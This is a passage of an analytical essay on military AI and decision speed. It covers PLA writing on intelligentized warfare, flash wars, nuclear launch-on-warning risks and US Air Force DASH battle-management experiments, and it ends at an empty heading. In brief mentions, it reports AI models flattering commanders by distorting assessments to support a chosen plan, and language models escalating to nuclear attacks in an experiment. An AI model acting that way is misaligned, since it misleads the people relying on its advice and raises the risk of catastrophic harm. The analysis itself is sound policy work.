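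CNA's footnotes on this minority cite six articles, five of which also appear in its footnotes on why humans will remain in charge or why machines cannot replace them. A writer can consistently hold both views, expecting machines to run a firefight and people to run the campaign, but the overlap means that CNA found hardly anyone who argued only for machine control. The exception was an article by Chen Xiaonan and Cong Hanwen, who expected "higher-level AI" to coordinate operations, control the pace of battle and make the decisions.

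Several writers expected AI to speed up the whole OODA loop, and some thought it would cut decisions from seconds to milliseconds or even nanoseconds. The nanosecond figure can only describe a step inside a computer. A radar pulse takes about 100,000 nanoseconds to reach an aircraft 15 kilometers away and return, and the loop cannot begin until the pulse returns.

Newspaper articles are weak evidence of what an army plans to do. Pollpeter and Kerrigan warn that the articles may not represent official policy and do not always match what the technology can do. One writer, citing unnamed media reports, stated that American forces had used a brain-control weapon in 2007 to make many Iraqi insurgents surrender. That an official outlet printed this claim suggests its editors do not check technical claims carefully. The sample is also small compared with the thousands of commentaries and papers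 that, according to CSET, Chinese strategists and academics have published on the subject. A search for "intelligent warfare" will also mostly find people who take the idea seriously.

The survey is better evidence of what officers are allowed to say in public than of what the PLA plans to do. In those three years, Chinese officers could disagree in the official press about how far to trust machines. Pollpeter and Kerrigan concluded that the PLA had not yet settled on an official understanding of intelligentized warfare, and that it probably could not write a doctrine until it did. They expected the PLA to adopt AI in the meantime. Evidence of its plans would come from budgets, contracts and trials, such as a Chinese test of AI in battalion staff work.

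### AGI in the *PLA Daily*

These writers were concerned with AI that fights or advises, and hardly at all with AI that builds better AI. *Reflections on Warfare Brought by AGI*, a full-page article by Rong Ming and Hu Xiaofeng in the *PLA Daily* on January 21, 2025, came closer to the subject of AI that builds better AI. It discusses artificial general intelligence (AGI), which the newspaper's editors describe in a note above the article as intelligence on a par with that of humans. Hu, the general who had studied Deep Green, also designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system.

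Rong and Hu begin with the objection that AI merely improves existing weapons. They concede that earlier hopes for cyber weapons now look exaggerated, but argue that AGI is different because it reacts faster than people, knows more and, "more importantly", accelerates scientific and technological progress. Much of the rest is a list of dangers. They expect AGI to reduce miscalculation, but warn that it could also make leaders overconfident. If it favors the attacker, striking first becomes the best defense. It is a much weaker deterrent if people keep the authority to fire, but if they give that authority up, machines decide who lives. They also ask whether anyone could supervise an AI more capable than people. They conclude that AI must remain under human control and that China should embrace AGI boldly but cautiously.

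Rong and Hu therefore discuss fast combat and faster science together. They also write that AGI has short development cycles and is in "continuous evolution", but they never say that AI would do the research that produces better AI. A reader who already accepts the research-speed thesis can easily infer this, since AI research is a branch of science and a machine that speeds up science should speed up its own development. Rong and Hu instead conclude that weapons will become smarter. They connect the tactical-speed thesis to a general acceleration of science, which falls short of an intelligence explosion.

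Some of the *PLA Daily*'s writers had used stronger words two years earlier. Koichiro Takagi, a colonel on Japan's Joint Staff, reviewed the roughly 370 articles on military theory that the newspaper published in 2023. In *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, Takagi (2025) reports that they included a prediction that AI would run future wars with tactics beyond human common sense and then "upgrade itself at high speed". He does not report how it would do this. The articles' usual model was AlphaZero, a later DeepMind program that learned Go by playing against itself. An intelligence explosion requires a program to get better at learning, whereas self-play only makes it better at the game. The articles also included an argument that AI would approach human intelligence but not surpass it until "the technological singularity" arrived. Here the term had the AI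 forecasters' meaning, and the argument concluded that humans would rule the battlefield for the foreseeable future.

The English translator of Rong and Hu's article found no visible follow-up to it, though the PLA may have discussed it in private. Public Chinese military discussion of AI in 2025 and 2026 turned to practical matters, such as procurement and the use of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek.

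### Doubts about machine command

Chinese officers expressed doubts soon after Chen's article. In September 2017, two of them published a piece titled, in Kania's translation, "Cool Thinking on Hot Artificial Intelligence". They warned that AI was not all-powerful and said the PLA should choose uses for it based on real military needs.

By 2023 the doubts had become more technical. Of the articles Takagi read, 132 discussed intelligentization, and 40 pointed to military decision-making as a use for AI. Several writers explained why this use might go wrong. Machine learning usually needs large amounts of labeled data, but reconnaissance and intercepted messages arrive without labels, and the enemy mixes false signals with true ones. A system like ChatGPT can give only random answers about military matters that its training data did not cover. Some writers also feared that operations would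 move faster than political leaders could decide, causing a crisis to escalate unintentionally.

Other writers in the same paper described a path to machine command in three phases. AI would first improve human decisions, for instance by finding similar wars in history. It would then draft whole operational plans, and finally dominate decisions from planning to combat. They cited AI's high scores on the American bar exam and a biology olympiad as evidence that it could outdo most commanders. They also argued that AI could predict future wars without studying past ones, as AlphaZero had learned Go without human games. But AlphaZero had the complete rules and an exact score for every game it played, while a wargame has only its designers' guesses about how a real battle would go, and self-play would teach the machine to exploit those guesses.

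Takagi argues that the PLA knows these problems and is betting on AI all the same, because it expects new forms of war in which the old problems no longer matter. One of the paper's articles compared them to the horse manure of early 20th-century London, a seemingly insoluble nuisance that disappeared when cars replaced horses. Takagi is reminded of Giulio Douhet, the Italian theorist of the 1920s who thought that bombing alone could win wars. This is a foreign officer's inference from a newspaper, and the newspaper gives him evidence for both sides. He counts the articles by subject but does not say how many of their authors were optimists, so "the PLA" may be overestimating AI only in some of its essays. Takagi himself does not fully commit to the charge. He ends with the German Blitzkrieg of 1940, when a new theory of war did work, and urges the United States and its allies to watch Chinese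 thinking closely. (He is wrong that the 2017 Party congress left intelligentization out. Xi's speech there is where CNA's survey begins.)

In 2026 the *PLA Daily* warned that AI models tell users what they want to hear, even when the user is plainly wrong, and called this a "severe threat", as Liu Zhen reports in *China's military warned against 'dangers of AI sycophancy' on the battlefield*. The newspaper blamed the way developers train models on human feedback. In a headquarters, such a model could distort its assessments to support a plan the commander had already chosen, and leave out the alternatives.

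Flattery of this kind might even speed up a staff's decisions, because nobody would lose time to an argument, but in Boyd's terms the staff would orient worse. The warning also suggests that the PLA expects to use AI to advise commanders, since a model can only flatter a commander who reads its advice. That fits Beijing's repeated public position that AI should not replace humans in battlefield decisions.

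### Reasons to hurry

American writers have used Chinese predictions as a reason for the United States to move faster. Kania cited speculation about a singularity in asking whether the American emphasis on human intuition would be feasible in fighting at machine speed. The National Interest's *China's Scary Vision of Future Warfare* quoted her line about "certain PLA thinkers" under a headline calling humans obsolete, though Chen had kept them as planners and commanders. In *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead*, Ben Noon and Chris Bassler argued openly that understanding China's push could "galvanize" American efforts "regardless of China's actual progress".

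Chinese writers have likewise looked to the United States, but they mostly cite American programs. PLA researchers closely followed the Third Offset, the Pentagon's mid-2010s effort to regain a technological lead with AI and robotics, and feared that a "generational gap" would open between the two forces. In March 2017 Lieutenant General Liu Guozhi, who headed the science and technology commission of China's top military body, warned that "whoever doesn't disrupt will be disrupted". According to a Hoover Institution essay, American concepts and initiatives "evidently intensified" China's own drive. Chen, at least, did not get the idea of a singularity from *On Hyperwar*, which appeared sixteen months after his article.

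The texts therefore show that writers on each side read the other's work and urged their own side to hurry. They do not show that either government bought a system or took a human out of a decision because of the other side's predictions. Both had other reasons to invest in AI, and the PLA's chief reason was that it was behind. It was still behind in 2024, according to *The Development and Challenges of China's Military Intelligentization* (Chai and Hsieh, 2024). Chai and Hsieh, researchers at a Taiwanese defense institute, thought that American technology restrictions and other obstacles would keep China from catching up in military AI soon, though it could partly compensate by using existing equipment in new ways.

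Foreign research has also given Chinese writers reasons for caution. When Rong and Hu asked whether machines should have the authority to fire, they cited an American experiment in which language models launched nuclear attacks even from a neutral posture. They credited it to Cornell University, a common mistake in press coverage. Cornell only hosts the website where the paper appeared, and the researchers came from institutions including Stanford, Georgia Tech and Northeastern.

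## Arguments for and against a decisive advantage from speed

American and Chinese writers who urge their own side to hurry usually rely, openly or not, on one short argument:

1. Machines make combat decisions faster than people do.
2. The side that decides faster wins.
3. Rivals will hand their combat decisions to machines.
4. So each side must do the same or lose.

Robert Work, a former deputy secretary of defense, asked how the United States would respond if its competitors "go to Terminators" whose decisions are bad but faster. Scharre quotes the question in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a charity that gives career advice. He fears an "arms race in speed", in which militaries automate more than they are comfortable with because they have to keep up.

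If machine speed is decisive only in fights between missiles and ships, then navies must automate missile defense, but we can't infer from this who should plan an air campaign.

### How much time a faster decision saves

Machines certainly calculate faster than people, and experiments have found that they draft plans much faster too. But a commander wants to know how soon the bomb will land, and thinking takes up only part of that time. Computer engineers had a similar problem in the 1960s, when they wanted to know how much a program would gain from extra processors. The computer scientist Gene Amdahl presented the argument behind what engineers now call Amdahl's law at a conference in 1967. Speeding up one part of a job cannot save more time than that part took, so the slowest steps that nobody has accelerated limit the whole. If a part takes up a share *p* of the original time and becomes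 *s* times as fast, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times as fast. However large *s* gets, the result stays below 1/(1 − *p*).

In a hypothetical air strike lasting 60 minutes from the start of the search to the explosion, the force takes 10 minutes to find the target, 19 to plan the attack and 6 to approve it, and the weapon flies for 25.

| Minutes | People plan and approve | Software plans, people approve | Software plans, nobody approves |
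|---|---|---|---|
| Find the target | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Plan | 19 | 1 | 1 |
| Approve | 6 | 6 | 0 |
| Weapon flight | 25 | 25 | 25 |
| Total | 60 | 42 | 36 |
| Speed-up | – | 1.43 times | 1.67 times |

Software that plans 19 times as fast makes the strike only 1.43 times as fast. Removing people from the approval step as well raises that to 1.67. Even if finding, planning and approving took no time, the weapon would still fly for 25 minutes, so the strike could be at most 2.4 times as fast.

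The table also shows why approval becomes tempting to cut. The officer still takes 6 minutes, but that is a seventh of the 42 minutes, up from a tenth of the original hour. If the weapon started only 5 minutes from the target, the strike would take 22 minutes, and approval would be more than a quarter of it.

The value of the saved minutes depends on the target. A bridge will still be there after 42 minutes, but if a mobile missile launcher drives off after 40, removing the 6 minutes of approval turns a miss into a hit. An aircraft already circling nearby, however, might cut the flight from 25 minutes to 10, which saves more than twice as much time as removing the officer. For similar reasons, the political scientist Michael Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, doubts that AI will let one country destroy another's mobile nuclear launchers, because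 the attacker would have to track many launchers at once, and they would have moved by the time it had passed on their positions and sent weapons.

### When there is no time for a person

When a ship is under missile attack, the enemy's weapon sets the time limit, so the crew cannot save time by moving an aircraft closer. If the crew first sees a missile 20 kilometers away, flying toward the ship at 1 kilometer per second, they have 20 seconds to destroy it.

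Suppose the ship's interceptor flies as fast as the missile. If an officer takes 10 seconds to confirm the threat and fire, the missile is then 10 kilometers away, and the interceptor reaches it 5 kilometers from the ship. If software fires after 1 second, the interceptor reaches the missile at 9.5 kilometers. Should that shot miss, the software can fire again a second later and still intercept the missile more than 4 kilometers away. If the officer's shot misses, the missile is 5 seconds from the ship, which leaves too little time for the officer to take another 10 seconds to fire. An officer who took a full minute to decide would not get a shot off before the missile arrived.

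People drop out of a decision when they have less time than they need to make it. Militaries already accept this in a few places. Wired's *Are AI-Powered Killer Robots Inevitable?* (2020) describes armored vehicles that shoot down an incoming rocket-propelled grenade before the crew knows about it, and an "Auto-Special" mode in which American ships running Aegis fire at incoming warheads according to rules that people wrote beforehand. In the interview, Scharre notes that such defenses have rarely been used in their automatic modes. He expects this kind of fighting to spread over several decades until swarms on both sides fight along a whole front, with people directing them from the sidelines like coaches.

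The time people need is harder to estimate than the time available. Scientific American's *Fully Autonomous Weapons Pose Unique Dangers to Humankind* puts the minimum for proper deliberation at about a minute, citing a century of psychological research. Its example is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer on watch in September 1983 when a new satellite system reported five incoming American missiles. Petrov doubted the system because it was new, and he could not see why the United States would start a nuclear war with only five missiles. Ground radars detected nothing. He reported a false alarm without being certain, and he was right. The system had misidentified sunlight on clouds as rocket engines. Petrov needed minutes to reach his judgment, and he had them because the supposed missiles had to cross half the world.

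When a complicated system fails, a minute may be far too little time for people to work out what to do. *Autonomous Weapons and Operational Risk*, Scharre's 2016 report for CNAS, describes the 1979 accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. The main failures happened within 13 seconds. Operators took eight minutes to discover that a cooling valve was shut, and two hours and 20 minutes to discover that another valve had stuck open. They had the authority to intervene all along but did not know what to do. A person supervising a swarm could be in the same position even in a battle that lasted for hours.

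The time available can also grow. A radar that sees the missile at 100 kilometers instead of 20 gives the crew 100 seconds, enough for the minute of thought. Software that recognizes a threat sooner has the same effect. Better machines can therefore bring people back into some decisions, which the usual argument for automation overlooks. Whether combat as a whole becomes too fast for people depends on whether weapons get faster and stealthier more quickly than sensors improve, which no law of computing determines.

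### Cheap prediction and human judgment

The University of Toronto economist Avi Goldfarb and the political scientist Jon Lindsay make the best-known case against expecting quick wars between machines. They published a short version for the Brookings Institution, *Artificial Intelligence in War* (2020), and a longer one, *Prediction and Judgment* (2022). They divide a decision into data, prediction, judgment and action. Prediction means filling in missing information, such as whether a shape in a photograph is a tank. Judgment means deciding what matters and how much. Software can predict rain, but a person has to decide whether staying dry is worth carrying an umbrella.

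Their main idea comes from economics. When bread gets cheaper, people buy more of it and want more butter, so butter becomes more valuable. Machine learning has made prediction easier, and in their view this makes judgment and good data more valuable in the same way. For example, a headquarters that can identify a thousand possible targets has to decide whether to strike each one.

Goldfarb and Lindsay think AI's usefulness in war depends on the quality of the data and the clarity of the goals. They expect machines to take over tasks with plentiful data and clear goals, such as logistics. Automation is risky when goals are clear but data are poor, because a weapon can efficiently attack the wrong target. Planning and intelligence work often have plenty of data but require hard judgments, so people and machines have to work together. Strategy and command usually lack both good data and clear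 goals, so people keep the advantage there. Lindsay (2023) adds that critics have argued since the Cold War that uncertainty frustrates ambitious military automation.

If software gets good at solving a problem, an intelligent opponent will change the problem by inventing new tactics, feeding the software false data or hiding among civilians. Goldfarb and Lindsay therefore think that AI could make wars longer and less decisive. Their National Interest article, *Artificial Intelligence And the Human Context of War*, gives the example of Ukraine, where AI was helping the defenders hold out early in the war, prolonging it. This is a fair argument against predictions of short wars, but each drone attack can still be over in seconds even if the war lasts for years.

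The economics also does not imply that a person will take part in every decision. Judgment can become more valuable while people exercise less of it during the fighting. If an officer takes six minutes to approve each strike, software that produces ten plans an hour will take up all of the officer's time, and at twenty plans an hour a queue will form. The officer's judgment is then the scarcest resource in the headquarters, as Goldfarb and Lindsay would predict, and that scarcity gives the army a strong incentive to hire more officers or to stop requiring their approval.

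### Judgment before the battle

An army could also get its officers' decisions in advance. Goldfarb and Lindsay concede that if people can define precisely when a machine should take an action, one judgment can cover many cases. Rules of engagement already work this way, as did the wide authority that the captain of the second destroyer received before the swarm arrived. An article in War on the Rocks describes how a commander might go further and state what an objective is worth in money and in friendly, enemy and civilian lives. Once someone has set those values and estimated the likelihood of each outcome, choosing an action is fairly simple arithmetic.

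Setting the values is the hard part, because a commander would have to decide how much weight to give civilian lives in situations nobody has imagined yet, and the enemy would look for situations the commander had missed. DKI APCSS's *Responsibility in Machine Age Warfare* (2026), from a US Defense Department institute, argues that following rules is different from exercising judgment, so a system may comply with every instruction and still do the wrong thing. Scharre's example is an order to use force in self-defense but not to start a war. An officer can work with such an order without knowing exactly what it means in practice, because the people who gave it trust the officer's judgment.

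Scharre's interviewer, Luisa Rodriguez, reasonably objected that developers can train language models to be cautious, and that such models know a great deal about what is at stake in a nuclear crisis, so they might not react to the warning of five missiles that Petrov received as a rigid program would. The objection has grown stronger as models have improved at following vague instructions. Goldfarb and Lindsay were describing machine learning as a prediction tool and expressly not artificial general intelligence, which Lindsay has since discussed separately. But a model that reasons sensibly about Petrov's case has probably read about it, so its reasoning there is little evidence of how it would handle a deception that an enemy had designed to fool it.

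The line between prediction and judgment is also less clear than the theory requires. According to a CSIS article, it will blur as staffs rely on machines at every level of command. Software that selects an officer's options, which worried Annett and Giordano, already does part of the officer's judging. Perry World House's *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading* similarly describes AI as moving parts of judgment into the system, ideally leaving people more time for higher-level choices. Engineers building the software, perhaps years before a battle, would then make some of the judgments that officers used to make during it.

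Making judgments earlier may also shift them to more senior people. Goldfarb and Lindsay think that armies will concentrate decisions at the top when leaders can specify them in advance, and spread them among junior staff when local details matter. *Automation and the Future of Command and Control* puts more emphasis on the risks at the top. Political leaders with fast systems might bypass the trained staff who would normally advise them, and might find preemptive war more appealing.

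Deciding in advance therefore works well for narrow tasks. An officer can decide in the morning that the ship will shoot at anything flying toward it at 1 kilometer per second, and that order will probably still be sound at noon. Nobody could write an equivalent instruction for a campaign, but commanders rarely have to make campaign decisions in only 20 seconds.

### Whether rivals have to copy each other

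Few analysts doubt that rivals will automate to some degree, but they disagree about how much. Scharre expects strong pressure to take people out of the loop "at least in certain kinds of scenarios", and thinks battlefield results will eventually overcome officers' reluctance, as tanks overcame the cavalry's. Horowitz gives more weight to that reluctance. Militaries want their weapons to work, test them strictly and like to keep full control of them, especially those that can cause mass destruction. Difficulty in validating AI has already slowed its adoption in the American armed forces.

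A government that expects its rivals to automate may do so itself, which can push those rivals to automate too. According to the Arms Control Association's review of Scharre's book *Army of None*, he warned that the reasoning behind the race could become a "self-fulfilling prophecy".

Even if a rival automates, copying it is only one possible response. The rival in Work's question makes bad decisions, and software that reacts at once to whatever it sees is easy to deceive with decoys. The planted signs in Spinney's example would fool it sooner than they fooled a human staff. But in the 20-second missile case, even an excellent decision is too late after thirty seconds, so a mediocre one made in one second is better. The pressure to match a rival's speed is real when time is that short. It is much weaker in the 60-minute strike, where the slower side can disperse its forces, hide them or put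 its own weapons closer.

Work's question also leaves out the harm that bad decisions can do at high speed. Thousands of copies of a program may all make the same mistake at once, whereas people make different ones. Scharre's 2016 report treats this as the main difference in risk between autonomous weapons and weapons whose use a person must approve. The report also traces one of the Patriot accidents of 2003, the loss of a British Tornado, partly to equipment that should have identified the jet as friendly but did not work. Training exercises had revealed that fault many times, but nobody had fixed it. Better equipment, rather than a faster decision, would have saved the Tornado's crew.

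### Speed and nuclear stability

Horowitz's 2019 article *When Speed Kills* examined how autonomous weapons would affect arms races and deterrence, including whether a crisis would turn into war and whether a war would escalate. According to *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills*, GovAI's summary of his talk on the subject, he considered the effects of greater operational speed and less human control over choices in battle. In 2017, Altmann and Sauer had complained in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that researchers were paying little systematic attention to such questions.

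According to NTI's *Risky Business*, Horowitz pointed out that a country fighting at machine speed can lose sooner as well as win sooner. In his 2026 article, he explains that a leader who expects AI to make conventional war very fast may fear losing, or dying in the first attack, before making any considered decision about nuclear weapons. The leader might therefore adopt "launch on warning", which means firing as soon as sensors report an attack, or might authorize subordinates in advance to fire. Either policy gives someone like Petrov less chance to catch a false alarm. Hurry also pushes people toward quick, intuitive judgments.

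This danger can arise even if the tactical-speed thesis is false. Horowitz notes that perception matters more than reality, so a government that merely believed in hyperwar could put its missiles on a hair trigger. The article in War on the Rocks that called for an automated American nuclear response is an extreme example of this reasoning. It argued that leaders might no longer have time to act, and proposed a system that would detect an attack and direct the response according to decisions made beforehand.

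Horowitz also gives counterarguments. War plans already provide for conventional defeat, and leaders dislike giving up control over escalation. Faster machines can also give people more time to think. If a missile takes 25 minutes to arrive and software cuts the time needed to confirm it from ten minutes to two, the leader gains eight minutes. Horowitz thinks the outcome depends mainly on how confident a country is that its nuclear forces would survive a first strike. A government with missile submarines safely at sea can wait to see whether an alarm is real, but one that expects to lose its whole arsenal in the first half hour can't, so it is more likely to automate in dangerous ways.

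Horowitz admits that nobody has the evidence to test any of this, since AI has barely entered nuclear systems. Still, the proposal in War on the Rocks assumes that the short time to decide is fixed, although better-hidden forces would lengthen it without removing people from the decision.

### Flash war

Scharre calls the worst outcome of machine speed a "flash war", in which automated systems on two sides react to each other and escalate before anyone can stop them. His article *A Million Mistakes a Second* (Foreign Policy, 2018) compares this to the sudden stock market crashes that trading programs have caused.

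The most famous flash crash happened in New York on May 6, 2010. FOW's *Big E-Mini trade on a bad day caused flash crash, say regulators* summarizes the official investigation. A fund manager's program sold about 35,000 E-Minis, which are futures contracts on the S&P 500 share index, between 2:32 and 2:45 p.m. Other sellers joined in, and buyers could not keep up. Selling of the futures pushed the index down about 3% in four minutes, according to PLANSPONSOR's *Regulators Release Flash Crash Probe Report*. At 2:45:28 the exchange's software stopped trading in the contract for five seconds. Prices steadied and then rose, even though the original program kept selling until 2:51.

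CME Group (2010), which runs the exchange, says the pause started the recovery by letting traders enter, change or cancel orders. Five seconds is too short for much human thought, so the pause probably helped mostly by interrupting the cycle in which one program's sales triggered another's.

Scharre's main caveat about his own analogy, that markets have circuit breakers and wars do not, slightly overstates the protection markets had in the 2010 flash crash. Benzinga quotes the official report as saying that the crash triggered none of the existing market-wide breakers, so the help that day came from one exchange's pause in trading one contract. Regulators added breakers for individual shares afterwards. CNNMoney's *Trading program sparked May 'flash crash'* (2010) explains that a price move of 10% within five minutes would stop trading in that share nationwide for the next five.

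More fundamentally, an exchange can halt trading for everyone at once, so stopping puts no trader at a disadvantage. An admiral can stop only one side's weapons, and the other side may keep shooting. The exchanges also canceled nearly 21,000 trades as mistakes, but nobody can undo the sinking of a ship. Both differences make war more dangerous than the analogy suggests.

In another respect, automated warfare is safer than automated trading. A trade takes place entirely inside computers, but most attacks need something to fly, sail or drive to its target. In the 60-minute strike, the 25 minutes of flight give leaders on both sides time to talk, and a fleet that has fired all its missiles has to stop. A flash war is therefore easiest to imagine where these delays are missing, such as between two fleets already within range of each other, or in cyberattacks. Even a flash war that ended in minutes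 could start a slower and larger war if a cyberattack accidentally damaged a nuclear warning system and the victim mistook this for the start of a first strike.

Flash wars may be possible even without autonomous weapons. Price, Walker and Wiley (2018), three American officers, wrote a fictional history in which the United States and China fight a limited nuclear exchange in May 2024. Neither side has deployed fully autonomous weapons, and human leaders authorize the exchange, but nobody afterwards is sure what caused it. The story is not evidence that such a war is likely, but it describes a danger that requiring human approval would not remove.

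Several writers have proposed substitutes for the missing breakers. Defense One (2015) contrasts the flash crash with Petrov and concludes that a person in the loop can be a "human circuit breaker". That works only when the person has enough time, as Petrov did, and would do little for a ship with 20 seconds left. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law, at the University of Pennsylvania, wants militaries to build breakers into their AI systems as the exchanges did. One side could do this alone by limiting how many shots a weapon may fire, or where, before it needs further human approval. The limit would contain a malfunction, but an enemy who learned of it could attack just after the weapon had stopped for approval.

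A circuit breaker that stops both sides needs an agreement between them. Horowitz suggests an agreement on incidents between autonomous systems, modeled on the Cold War agreement on incidents at sea. Governments would share information about the autonomous systems they deploy. The agreement could not halt an exchange of fire that lasts a few seconds, but it might help the two governments recognize the exchange as an accident before they ordered a slower, larger response.

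## Experiments and wargames with machine decision-makers

Since 2025 the US Air Force has timed software against its personnel in a series of experiments called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming, or DASH. The experiments take place in an unclassified office in downtown Las Vegas. Programmers from several companies and the Air Force get two weeks to write software for battle managers, the people who direct aircraft and weapons during a fight. The battle managers then work through simulated problems with and without the software.

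Each sprint in 2025 covered a small piece of the job. According to DefenseScoop's *AI tools accelerated battle management decisions during latest Air Force DASH wargame*, the Air Force has divided command into 52 separate decisions. The programmers automate one function at a time.

The Air Force reported that software in the first sprint made a staff's decisions seven times as fast. According to Breaking Defense's *AI Transformational Model accelerates battle staff decision-making ‘seven-fold’ in Air Force experiment*, a mixed American and Canadian staff fought one scenario in the usual way, then a similar one with the software. The second time, they dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions. But they had also had some practice by then, and the design can't separate the effects of practice and software. A second staff that started with the software would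 have helped.

### DASH 2: 16, 120 or 400 times as fast

The second sprint, in July 2025, dealt with choosing the best available weapon for a target, which is slower work than it sounds. Captain Steven Mohan, one of the battle managers, told DefenseScoop that a strike may need two different weapons on separate airplanes, a supporting intelligence aircraft and a data link between them. The simulation also included Army missile defenses, Navy destroyers, satellites and cyber weapons, which Air Force battle managers rarely handle.

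The software made recommendations in less than ten seconds and generated 30 times more options than people working alone, according to the Department of War's *Air Force Experiments With AI, Boosts Battle Management Speed, Accuracy*. Two companies each produced more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or roughly 300 per problem. An officer who spent ten seconds on each of the 6,000 would need almost 17 hours to read them. The software ranked its suggestions and the battle manager chose from the list, so the quality of the ranking mattered much more than the number of options.

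Officials have given figures that imply very different speed-ups. Major General Robert Claude, who represents the Space Force on the team behind DASH, told reporters that people had produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the software ten in about eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from this that the software was 400 times as fast. That ratio compares the number of plans produced per unit of time. The wait for a set of plans fell from about 16 minutes to about eight seconds, a factor of 120. Colonel John Ohlund, the team's director, told DefenseScoop that the machines made recommendations "sixteen-fold faster". He did not say how the team had measured this, and the figure may include the time people spent using the software.

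The extra time people need would explain a gap of that size. If an officer spends two minutes checking the software's plans before choosing one, the process takes two minutes and eight seconds instead of 16 minutes, which is 7.5 times as fast rather than 120 times.

Claude's remarks suggest that the machine's plans needed checking. He said that they "weren't necessarily completely viable". Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force Grapples with Limitations of AI* reports his example, a plan that used infrared-guided weapons in cloudy weather. The official account described the software's accuracy as "on par with human performance". Both statements can be true, because people also make mistakes. Ohlund said that about 70% of one company's recommendations were valid, and that fixing a single algorithm would have raised this to more than 90%.

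That is encouraging for two weeks of programming. But if one fix could remove most of the errors, most of them had the same cause, so the software was prone to the kind of repeated mistake that Scharre fears from autonomous weapons. Claude also described the errors as subtle. Subtle errors take more expertise to catch, so an officer may need longer than expected to check a plan that the software produced quickly.

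### DASH 3 and the 97% figure

In September 2025 the Air Force gave the software the harder task of producing a whole "battle course of action", which might include the bomber's route, its refueling, the jamming of enemy radars and the suppression of air defenses. Seven teams of programmers took part, with battle managers from the United States, Canada and Britain. According to the Air Force's own account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management* (Henley, 2026), the machines needed less than a minute, while people took around 19 minutes. The account also reports that 97% of the best system's plans were viable and tactically valid, compared with 48% of the people's.

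Henley also quotes Ohlund as saying that the machines were "up to 90% faster", which does not fit those times. A 90% saving, the most that "up to" allows, would cut 19 minutes to almost two, but the machines took less than one minute, a saving of about 95% or more. If "90% faster" instead means 1.9 times the human speed, the machines would have taken ten minutes. The software was clearly much faster, but these figures are too inconsistent to support a precise estimate.

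The 97% is the best system's score, and Henley gives no scores for the others, so the comparison is between the best of seven systems and the average of the other group. The Air Force could reasonably reply that it would buy only the best system, but it should then test that system again on new problems, since the winner of one contest may have been partly lucky. Henley also doesn't say how many plans the percentages are based on.

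Weather is another reason for caution. The simulation could not fully model it, so the organizers announced effects such as a closed airfield themselves. Claude's example of a faulty plan two months earlier had failed to account for cloud, and DASH 3 did little to test whether the programmers had fixed that problem.

The human participants scored 48% under difficult conditions, which Ohlund described in an interview for Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment*. The organizers put participants under time pressure and deliberately chose problems outside their normal training, such as protecting a disabled Navy ship. One participant was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. Everyone had to use unclassified substitutes for the networks and data they knew. They had about 20 pages of documents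 to read beforehand, and under stress they forgot or misremembered some of what they had read.

The software had received the same documents, but the company with the best system had first cleaned up every spreadsheet and translated the written guidance into a form its program could use. The reported time of "under a minute" does not include that work. In a war, new reports would keep arriving in messy formats, and people or software would have to clean them too. But a real war would also give tired people unfamiliar problems, so I would not dismiss the result as rigged.

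None of the companies' tools was ready for real staffs to use, Ohlund said, and producing courses of action is one of 13 steps toward a plan that forces can carry out. If all 13 steps took equally long, software that did this one instantly would shorten the whole process by only about 8%. Amdahl's law limits the gain here, as it did for the air strike. The gain would be larger if this step takes longer than average, which it may well do.

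### Joining the steps together

In May 2026 the Air Force ran an experiment called MASH, for "Multi-DASH", in which it tried to automate three functions in a row. One program recommended what could be done about a target, a second ranked the weapons for doing it, and a third planned the support those weapons would need. The three programs in each run came from different companies, and an "orchestrator" built by the Air Force Research Laboratory passed data between them.

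The only figure from it comes from Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager quoted in Henley's *Space Force integrates with Air Force in AI sprint*. Sochia said his team had needed 50 minutes to an hour for one tasking a week earlier, and could do five or six in that time with the tool. That is ten to 12 minutes each if the team did them one after another. One captain's recollection is weak evidence, and a week of practice must have helped a little, but a gain of five or six times is more informative than DASH 2's 400 because it covers more of the job and includes the people doing it. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* reported that Ohlund could offer only "initial trends" in July because the team was still analyzing the data.

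Sochia's figure is another measure of throughput. A headquarters that clears five times as many taskings in an hour is more useful, but a team that needs ten minutes for each is still far slower than the speeds at which people can no longer take part in the process. The software in these experiments made staffs much faster, but the staffs still made the decisions.

### Dogfights

*'Let the AI do it'* (Stassis, 2026) reports former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall's view that once AI does "a better job of deciding who to kill than the person", the Air Force should let it decide. A machine could meet that standard without being faster than a person. In a dogfight, though, better decisions are hard to separate from faster ones, because a pilot who aims a second late misses.

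In August 2020 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, held a contest called the AlphaDogfight Trials. Eight teams entered programs that flew simulated F-16s against each other at close range, with guns only. The winning program, from a small company, Heron Systems, then beat an experienced Air Force F-16 pilot in all five simulated rounds. The pilot changed tactics in the last round and survived longer.

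The simulator gave the program the other aircraft's exact position and movement, while the pilot had to keep the enemy in view through a virtual-reality headset. The program also took head-on shots that Air Force training rules forbid because the aircraft might collide, a risk that didn't matter in a simulator where nobody could die. It did aim very precisely, and no human could have approved each burst of fire in time. But the contest left out the hardest part of most air combat, which is finding and identifying an enemy who is trying to hide, often at a distance only missiles can reach.

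The Air Force and DARPA then moved to real aircraft. AI programs first flew the X-62A, a modified F-16, in December 2022. In September 2023 they flew it in mock dogfights against an F-16 with a human pilot. Safety pilots aboard the X-62A could switch the AI off but did not need to during the dogfights. DARPA did not say which aircraft won. The flights provided evidence that such software can fly a real jet close to another while following safety rules. They did not show whether it would beat a good pilot when both had to rely on imperfect sensors.

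### A Chinese staff test

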